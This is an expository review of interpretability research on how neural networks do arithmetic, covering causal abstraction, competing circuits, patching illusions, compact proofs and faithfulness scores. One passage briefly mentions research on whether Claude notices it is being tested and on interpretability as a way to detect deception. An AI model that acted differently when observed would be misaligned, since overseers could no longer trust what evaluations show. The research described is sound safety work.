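If the translation may be as elaborate as we like, causal abstraction rules out almost nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer.
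- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Suppose a network looks up 36+59 in a memorised table, but someone claims that it adds by columns. Its state for 36+59 differs from its state for every other sum, so an elaborate enough map can recognise that state and label it "carry 1". When we change the label to "carry 0", the map converts it back into a state that makes the network answer 85. The network passes the test even though the map, rather than the network, did the column addition.

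Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice, using a reversible neural network as the map. They tested it on a small network that compares two pairs, much as in the example above. Swaps made with a rotation worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, while those made with the neural map worked almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex map succeeded in over 80% of swaps even when the small network's weights were random.

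The next experiment used Pythia language models and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient, and the proposed algorithm tracks the order of the names. The neural map achieved 100% accuracy even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers.

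One proposed algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step, still failed the test. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasise how hard such artificial maps are to find, but the other results show that some are easy enough to learn.

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, though Sutter and colleagues say that they cannot formally justify this preference. In the largest Pythia model tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer neural map was almost perfect throughout. This suggests that the linear map is the better guide to what the model has learned. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task.

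Allowing only linear maps is less limiting for arithmetic than it might seem. Although a circle is curved, it lies in a plane, so swapping two straight directions is enough to move a number along it. However, *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can find features that imitate the hypothesised variable by linking causally unrelated ones. More flexible maps increase this risk. In one test, such a map let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

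Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues fitted their neural map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Feucht and colleagues' swaps between plain sums and calendar questions are reassuring because a map that had only memorised how to produce the right sums would be unlikely to also produce the right months.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

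In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a tiny network. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and only 18 connections, so they could test every possible circuit.

They first found circuits and then interpreted them, as Nikankin and colleagues did with Llama's heuristic neurons. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. They then tried the opposite strategy, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network, as Feucht and colleagues did. Both algorithms they tested fitted perfectly, with 159 ways in total to match their variables to the network's neurons.

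Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

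These totals make the disagreement look larger than it is, because two circuits count as different explanations even if they differ by a single connection, and 85 circuits drawn from only 18 connections must overlap heavily. It is more troubling that two algorithms passed the same swaps. But XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. The 10,000 two-digit sums allow far more tests, with 100 million ordered pairs for swapping, although passing them all still wouldn't prove that only one algorithm fits.

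Language models have a similar problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. In a large model, the score for "95" is the sum of contributions from thousands of components, and many different subsets give nearly the same total. The answer stays the same as long as "95" has the highest score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence of multiple faithful circuits for the same behaviour in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

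A circuit that suffices for addition may therefore be one of many. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested the circuits it had found and concluded that they were not functionally interchangeable, which makes having many of them more of a problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models, using questions in ordinary language. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, so the problem may be smaller for sums that a model answers confidently. The results also depended on the method. Setting neurons to zero gave the opposite results from replacing the same neurons' activations with those from other inputs.

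### Patching a direction the model doesn't use

A swap can also produce the predicted answer by a route that the network normally leaves idle. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrate this with a network of three hidden neurons that simply copies its input. For an input *x*, the neurons have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

$$0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

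In normal operation, only *h*₃ carries the number to the output. *h*₁ contains the number but does not affect the output, while *h*₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we run the network on 36 and patch in the state for 59, but only along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The two states differ by 23 in *h*₁, and the patch divides this difference equally between the two neurons:

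$$(36,\ 0,\ 36) \rightarrow (47.5,\ 11.5,\ 36)$$

The output is now 2×11.5 + 36 = 59, as if we had replaced the input, although *h*₃ still contains 36. The patch copied information from a neuron that does not affect the output into one that is normally inactive.

They found what looks like the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences about one person giving something to another. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction in an MLP that earlier research had judged unimportant for the task. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but the reduction was only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference. Patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it on average, and the reduction was still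 127.5% after the same kind of removal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In their own study of the language model Alpaca, about 85% of swaps worked. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that consistently shifts the model's preference by half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer.

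Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the three-neuron network, they calculate that *h*₃ keeps only 20% of its effect when they remove the part that cannot influence the output. The figure is this low because they leave the remaining direction shorter than before, while Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a direction of length one. If the remaining direction is rescaled to length one, *h*₃ keeps its full effect. So does the suspicious direction, because a network with a single output has only one direction that can change that output. The toy network therefore supports Wu and colleagues' broader point that this test can't always separate good directions from bad ones.

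The evidence from GPT-2 is stronger because it includes a test that patches the whole MLP. If replacing everything in a component has no effect, an effect from replacing only one direction within it is suspicious. In the studies of arithmetic, Feucht and colleagues and Juan and colleagues swapped directions in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think such suspicious effects are less likely.

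### When several explanations can be right

Two different explanations of the same network can be compatible. Wu and colleagues compare the three-neuron network to the formula *x* − *x* + *x*, in which either positive *x* can count as the copy of the input. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. They see no need for a unique explanation if explanations only have to support prediction and control.

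Some accounts of addition are compatible in this way. A neuron that responds most strongly to sums ending in 5 can be described by either a rule or a wave, and the Clock describes what a modular-addition network computes as a whole, even where the first layer works like a Pizza. Other accounts conflict. If the tens digit depends on a carry from the units digit in one account but not in another, changing the units digit inside the model should show which account is wrong.

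Geiger, Harding and Icard think a good explanation must also extend beyond the cases used to find it. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces, and we explain this by the pairwise algorithm. We should then expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, we overestimated what the child had learned. Researchers see only a sample of a model's behaviour and often want to know what it will do on other inputs or after more training. An artificial map is little help with this, even if it gives perfect control on the original inputs.

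This goal can favour an explanation that fits slightly less well. An "algorithm" that listed every wrong answer GPT-J gives to two-digit sums would match the model better than exact addition does. But none of those answers would count as a mistake under it, and it would predict nothing about sums missing from the list. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that we can say a model misrepresents something only if we give priority to a simpler algorithm that the model follows imperfectly.

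### A test for 36+59

The existing accounts of 36+59 are hard to compare because they come from different models, prompts and methods. A fair test would apply them to the same model and sums, and use an intervention for which they predict different answers. It would also include a simple baseline and numbers outside the range used to fit the accounts.

Llama 3.1-8B would be a suitable model because it rarely gets two-digit sums wrong. The test could compare the circle account, which gets the tens digit without a carry, with a column account, which needs one.

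The intervention would change the last digit of 59 inside the model and leave the rest of the number alone. In an early layer, at the token "59", we would take the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 and set their positions to those for 12. These circles would then represent a number ending in 2, while the circles with longer periods would still represent 59. We should find the circles using only the encodings of numbers, without training them to produce particular answers, so that the fit doesn't build in the result.

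The column account predicts 88, because 6+2 produces no carry and the tens add up to 8. The circle account predicts 98, the number ending in 8 that is closest to 95. If Llama's circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 count equally, the Clock's scoring formula gives 98 a score of 5.50 and 88 a score of 3.95.

A simple baseline that keeps the 9 of the original answer and replaces its last digit also predicts 98. The same intervention on 39+59 distinguishes this baseline from the circle account.

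| What the model does after the change | 36+59 | 39+59 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the change | 95 | 98 |
| Adds by columns, with a carry | 88 | 91 |
| Adds on separate circles | 98 | 101 |
| Keeps the original answer except for its last digit | 98 | 91 |
| Treats the whole number as 12 | 48 | 51 |

Each row makes a different pair of predictions, but a real test would need many such sums. The column and circle accounts predict different answers whenever the new last digit differs from the old one by at least six. For smaller changes, they usually predict the same answer. This happened when researchers reversed Claude's features for a last digit of 6 and it answered 98. Column addition of 39 and 59 also gives 98, so the result can't show which account is right.

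Small changes still help check the intervention. Changing the 9 of 59 to a 7 should produce 93 under either account. If it doesn't, either the chosen directions don't isolate the last digit or the mixed state is too unlike anything the model normally encounters. In both cases, we couldn't interpret the results of larger changes.

Two further controls would guard against the problems found by Sutter and colleagues and by Makelov and colleagues. Swapping the same number of random directions should not produce the predicted answers, and neither should running the full procedure on a copy of Llama with random weights. It would also help to try the procedure on a network whose algorithm is known, such as the hand-built network in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), adapted to addition.

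Finally, we should find the directions using numbers below 100, leaving out the numbers in the test, and then try them on larger sums. For 136+259, the same change to the last digit of 259 should turn 395 into 388 if Llama adds by columns and into 398 if it adds on circles. If the predictions held for two-digit sums but not for these, the account might still be right about 36+59, since a model may encode three-digit numbers differently, but it would explain only how Llama adds small numbers.

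The experiment would not settle whether Llama's neurons are better described as waves or as heuristics. Rules for the last digit and approximate size of the sum could also lead to 98. For 39+59, they could favour 91 or 101, depending on where the size ranges begin and end.

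## Measuring how much has been explained

A list of every multiplication GPT-J performs when it processes "36+59=" would have more than 20 billion entries. It would be accurate, leave nothing out, and match the model's intermediate steps exactly, but few people would call it a good explanation of how GPT-J adds.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect criteria for good explanations from the philosophy of science, which they call explanatory virtues. The list of multiplications lacks two of these, simplicity and unification. An explanation unifies observations if it accounts for many of them together. The list for 36+59 does not explain 37+59, which would need another 20 billion entries.

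For observations that researchers already have, Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this as

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

where *E* is the explanation and the *x*'s are the observations. The score is positive when the explanation makes the observations more probable together than separately. But the formula cannot tell a rule from a list when both are exact. An explanation that predicts every answer with certainty makes all these probabilities 1, so it scores zero whether it is a procedure for addition or a table of 10,000 sums. Only simplicity then separates the two.

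There are several ways to measure an explanation's simplicity, and they can give different results. We could count the entities in the explanation, measure its length, or find the shortest program that generates it. A table of all correct two-digit sums has 10,000 entries, but a one-line program can print it. A table of GPT-J's answers has the same number of entries but would probably need a much longer program, because about a fifth of the answers are wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the choice of measure as an open question. They favour a method called compact proofs because it scores accuracy and simplicity together.

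### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the idea that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove something about it without running it on every input. They turn an explanation *E* into a program *V* that reads the network's weights θ and returns a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy:

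$$V(\theta, E) \le \mathrm{accuracy}(\theta)$$

The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so nobody can raise it by asserting that the network is accurate. A better explanation gives a higher guarantee with the same amount of computation, or the same guarantee with less.

We could measure a network's exact accuracy on two-digit addition by running it on all 10,000 sums, without understanding how it works. Suppose our explanation is that the network adds its encodings of the two numbers and scores the possible answers from the total alone. An idealised network that did exactly this would score the answers identically for all 96 pairs that add up to 95, so we would need to check only 199 totals, from 0 to 198.

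We would then use the weights to calculate how much the real network can differ from the ideal one. If "95" beats every other answer by at least 3 points in the ideal network, and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 2, the real network must get all 96 pairs right, including 36+59. If the differences could reduce the lead by 4, we couldn't guarantee any of the 96, even if the network solves them all.

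Gross and colleagues tried this on a task simpler than addition, finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, and these reached an average accuracy of 99.92%. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. From this explanation the researchers built 102 proof strategies, four of which appear here:

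| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also group the small numbers together and take the worst case | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Also reduce attention to a single direction, with a quick limit on the error | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

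The last column gives the paper's measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers we would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. Running every input uses no structure, so we would have to look up 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. Proofs that used more of the explanation left fewer numbers to look up and needed less computation, but they guaranteed less because the explanation only approximates the network. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees tended to be higher for networks whose attention fitted the single direction more closely.

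Unlike an ordinary ablation, a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts of the network take the worst possible values, so small errors can add up to a very loose bound. Attention scores, for example, come from multiplying several matrices. Gross and colleagues could approximate the product well, but when they approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

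### Proofs about modular addition and other groups

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied this standard to the Pizza algorithm, in which a network averages two points on a circle and its MLP then doubles the angle of the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues had already confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every input, and Yip and colleagues explained how the neurons do it.

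Each neuron reads a wave with its own phase φ, and its output weights form another wave whose phase is almost exactly 2φ. If there were infinitely many neurons, with phases spread evenly round the circle, their total contribution to the candidate answer *c* would be

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

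The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. The real MLP has 512 neurons, and it approximates the area under this curve with one rectangle per neuron. A neuron's phase determines its rectangle's position, and its weights determine the width.

This explanation makes a short proof possible. The relevant curve's slope is never steeper than 2, which limits how far a rectangle of known width can miss the area of its strip. Adding up these limits takes one pass over the neurons, whatever the inputs. For the main network's four frequencies, the proof bounded the relative error at 48% to 70%, while the real error was 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues count any bound below 100% as informative, but most of the gap remains unexplained. Their proof can't account for overestimates in one strip cancelling underestimates in the next.

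The account also fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had neurons that all read and wrote at matching frequencies. In those 100 networks, the integration error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

The closer look also resolved a puzzle. The Pizza formula explained 86% of the variation in the main network's scores, but the Clock formula explained 98%, although the network's constant attention rules out the Clock's way of adding. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker wave in each neuron, at twice its main frequency. This wave contributes roughly

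$$-\cos w_k(a-b)\,\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

which favours the correct answer precisely where the Pizza is weak. For 20+50 modulo 59, where the Pizza's scores at frequency 1 nearly vanish, −cos *w*(*a*−*b*) is almost 1, so the extra wave fills the gap. The earlier descriptions of the Pizza had missed this.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and performing two in a row has the same effect as a single one, much as adding two numbers modulo 59 gives another number. One earlier team had explained such networks by matrix multiplication, and another by cosets, which are sets of rearrangements that a neuron treats alike.

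Wu and colleagues found that the neurons' weights also encode a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and that rearranging the objects rearranges the vectors. In an idealised network with this structure, a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the correct answer, so a single run checks all 14,400 questions. The rest of the proof bounds the difference between the idealised network and the real one.

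The researchers trained 100 networks. Using the new explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. Computing a guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. For about half of the networks, they could not guarantee any accuracy. Many of those departed from the explanation in identifiable ways, such as lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks without these departures, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

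Proofs based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network, although all the networks had the coset pattern. A successful proof is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a failed one is only weak evidence against it, because the explanation may be true but incomplete, or the proof may be needlessly pessimistic. Positive results from interventions were weak evidence in this case, because Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not hold.

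### How far guarantees have reached

All these proofs concern networks small enough to test on every input. Researchers had to write each proof by hand, which was the main obstacle to proving similar results for larger networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct such a proof, in principle, from a crosscoder, a network that learns a single set of features for all of a model's layers. It then tries this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories.

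The method gives informative limits for individual MLP layers but none for the whole model. The reason is again the accumulation of errors. If ε is the largest possible error after a layer, then

$$\varepsilon^{l} \le K^{l}\varepsilon^{l-1} + \text{new error}$$

where *K* is the most by which layer *l* can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer could double an error, an error of 0.01 after the first of GPT-J's 28 layers could exceed a million by the last. In practice errors rarely grow like this, but a worst-case proof has to allow for it.

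Other guarantees apply to larger models but cover less. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied networks that replace parts of a model, such as transcoders. Working on GPT-2 one layer at a time, they proved limits on how far the replacement can differ from the original layer when words are swapped for synonyms. The differences grew in later layers, until they doubted that the features still meant anything. Special training cut the proven limit at one layer by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive the swaps. GPT-2 itself is partly responsible, since changing a single word altered its next-token prediction in 21% of cases. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly extend findings about attention from one input to a range of nearby inputs.

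The largest models so far come from He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, who replace proof with statistics. They test claims such as "these two attention heads carry the answer in more than 90% of swaps" and keep running interventions until the chance of wrongly accepting the claim is at most α. The average number of interventions needed is at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

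where *D*\* is the information that one intervention gives for telling the model apart from the most similar one in which the claim is false. With α at 5% and *D*\* at 0.01, that makes about 300. In seven models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits.

That is about the size of Llama 3.1-8B, but the certificates establish only which components suffice to carry an answer. They do not show how those components compute it, and they do not limit the model's errors on prompts outside the population tested.

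The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, is trying a third approach, which seeks good estimates instead of worst-case proofs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any input, by tracking the averages, variances and higher-order statistics of its activations from layer to layer. On MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat random sampling with the same amount of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But the weights were random, so there was no learned algorithm to explain, and nobody has yet shown the same result for trained networks in general.

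### What "96% faithful" measures

Most studies of arithmetic report percentages instead of guarantees. Many of these percentages, like Nikankin and colleagues' faithfulness score, place the explained part of a model on a scale from a baseline at 0% to the intact model at 100%. *Interactions between crosscoder features* calculates such a score from the loss. The score depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 0.1 and a circuit for addition has a loss of 0.5. If researchers build the baseline by setting components to zero, its loss might be 10.1, so the circuit would recover 9.6 of the 10 points and score 96%. If they use average activations instead, the baseline's loss might be only 2.1, and the same circuit would recover 1.6 of 2 points and score 80%. Scores can also vary by layer. In the story-writing model, the crosscoder's reconstructions scored above 90%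 in the first layer and 13% in the last.

The figures for addition and related tasks differ in more than their baselines:

| Explanation | Figure | What it measures | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit in Llama 3 8B (Nikankin and colleagues) | 96% | Correct answer's logit relative to the highest logit, compared with a model whose components are all averaged | Problems the model solved |
| Helix in GPT-J (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | 86% | Rise in the correct answer's logit, compared with patching in the real state | Sums the model solved |
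| Five waves in a small network (Nanda and colleagues) | 95% | Variance explained in the logits | Every possible question |
| Answer directions for plain sums in Llama 3.1-8B (Feucht and colleagues) | 97% | Swaps that gave the predicted answer | Sums the model solved |
| Short proof for the largest of four numbers (Gross and colleagues) | 95% | Guaranteed accuracy | Every possible question |

It would be a mistake to rank the explanations by these percentages. The helix has the lowest, but it replaces the model's state with a formula in nine quantities, while the circuit keeps the original attention heads and MLPs without explaining how they work. The percentages also don't penalize size, so the whole of Llama 3 8B, treated as a circuit for itself, would score 100%, as would the list of 20 billion multiplications.

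Gauderis and colleagues propose setting a minimum for faithfulness, then looking for the shortest explanation that meets it. Even then, the faithfulness score depends on the choice of inputs. For example, exact addition predicts all of GPT-J's answers on the sums the model gets right, but only about 80% of its answers on all 10,000 sums.

Using too few prompts is another weakness. With 100 prompts, a circuit that truly works 90% of the time will often appear to work 87% or 93% of the time. The problem is worse when researchers compare many circuits on the same prompts and keep the best, because the best score is partly due to luck. In tests on GPT-2 models, He and colleagues compared up to 16,384 sets of attention heads. Using estimates from 100 prompts, they accepted false claims close to the threshold 38% of the time.

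### Whether completeness is the right aim

Many researchers no longer aim for complete explanations. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can test. It now measures progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for practical goals such as detecting deception. Nanda, who leads the team, claimed in a 2023 study to have fully reverse engineered modular addition.

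In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cites Anthropic research on whether Claude notices that someone is testing it, in which adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says that fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he sees no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarises the alternative as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques.

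Anthropic also describes its interpretability work largely by its uses. The team increasingly applies its methods to real models to find unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. One method trains Claude to translate its internal states into ordinary language, which could be useful even if the translation leaves a lot out.

Research on arithmetic offers some support for judging explanations by how useful they are. Bai and colleagues only partly explained why small transformers fail at multiplication, but their explanation was enough to design a remedy that worked. Usefulness is an imperfect test of understanding, though, since Wen and colleagues used probes to correct some of Qwen3's wrong digits without settling how the model computes carries.

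Those who want guarantees reply that the ambitious programme has hardly been tried at the right scale. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that it considers hard to explain, and argued that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models. Fully understanding a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can do the same for billions.

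Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, proposes an intermediate target for such networks, which is to estimate a network's loss from its weights at least as accurately as sampling does with the same computing power. He reports that this can be surprisingly difficult even for tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Researchers can use this target without agreeing on what counts as an explanation, and an account that merely sounds right will not meet it.

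A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a different objection, which is that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries. Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would make possible before he had the theory. This is a reason for some people to do basic research, but it doesn't help identify which basic research will be useful.

Much of the disagreement is about how rare a failure an explanation must rule out. Nobody needs a proof for two-digit sums, because a computer can test all 10,000. But there are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, and testing a billion per second would take about 3,000 years. A random sample would reveal a common mistake with carries, and a partial explanation might be enough to fix it. But a million random sums would almost certainly miss a failure that affects one pair in a trillion. Ruling out that failure requires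 an explanation that covers every component that could cause it, and so far researchers have such explanations only for networks they could have tested on every input.
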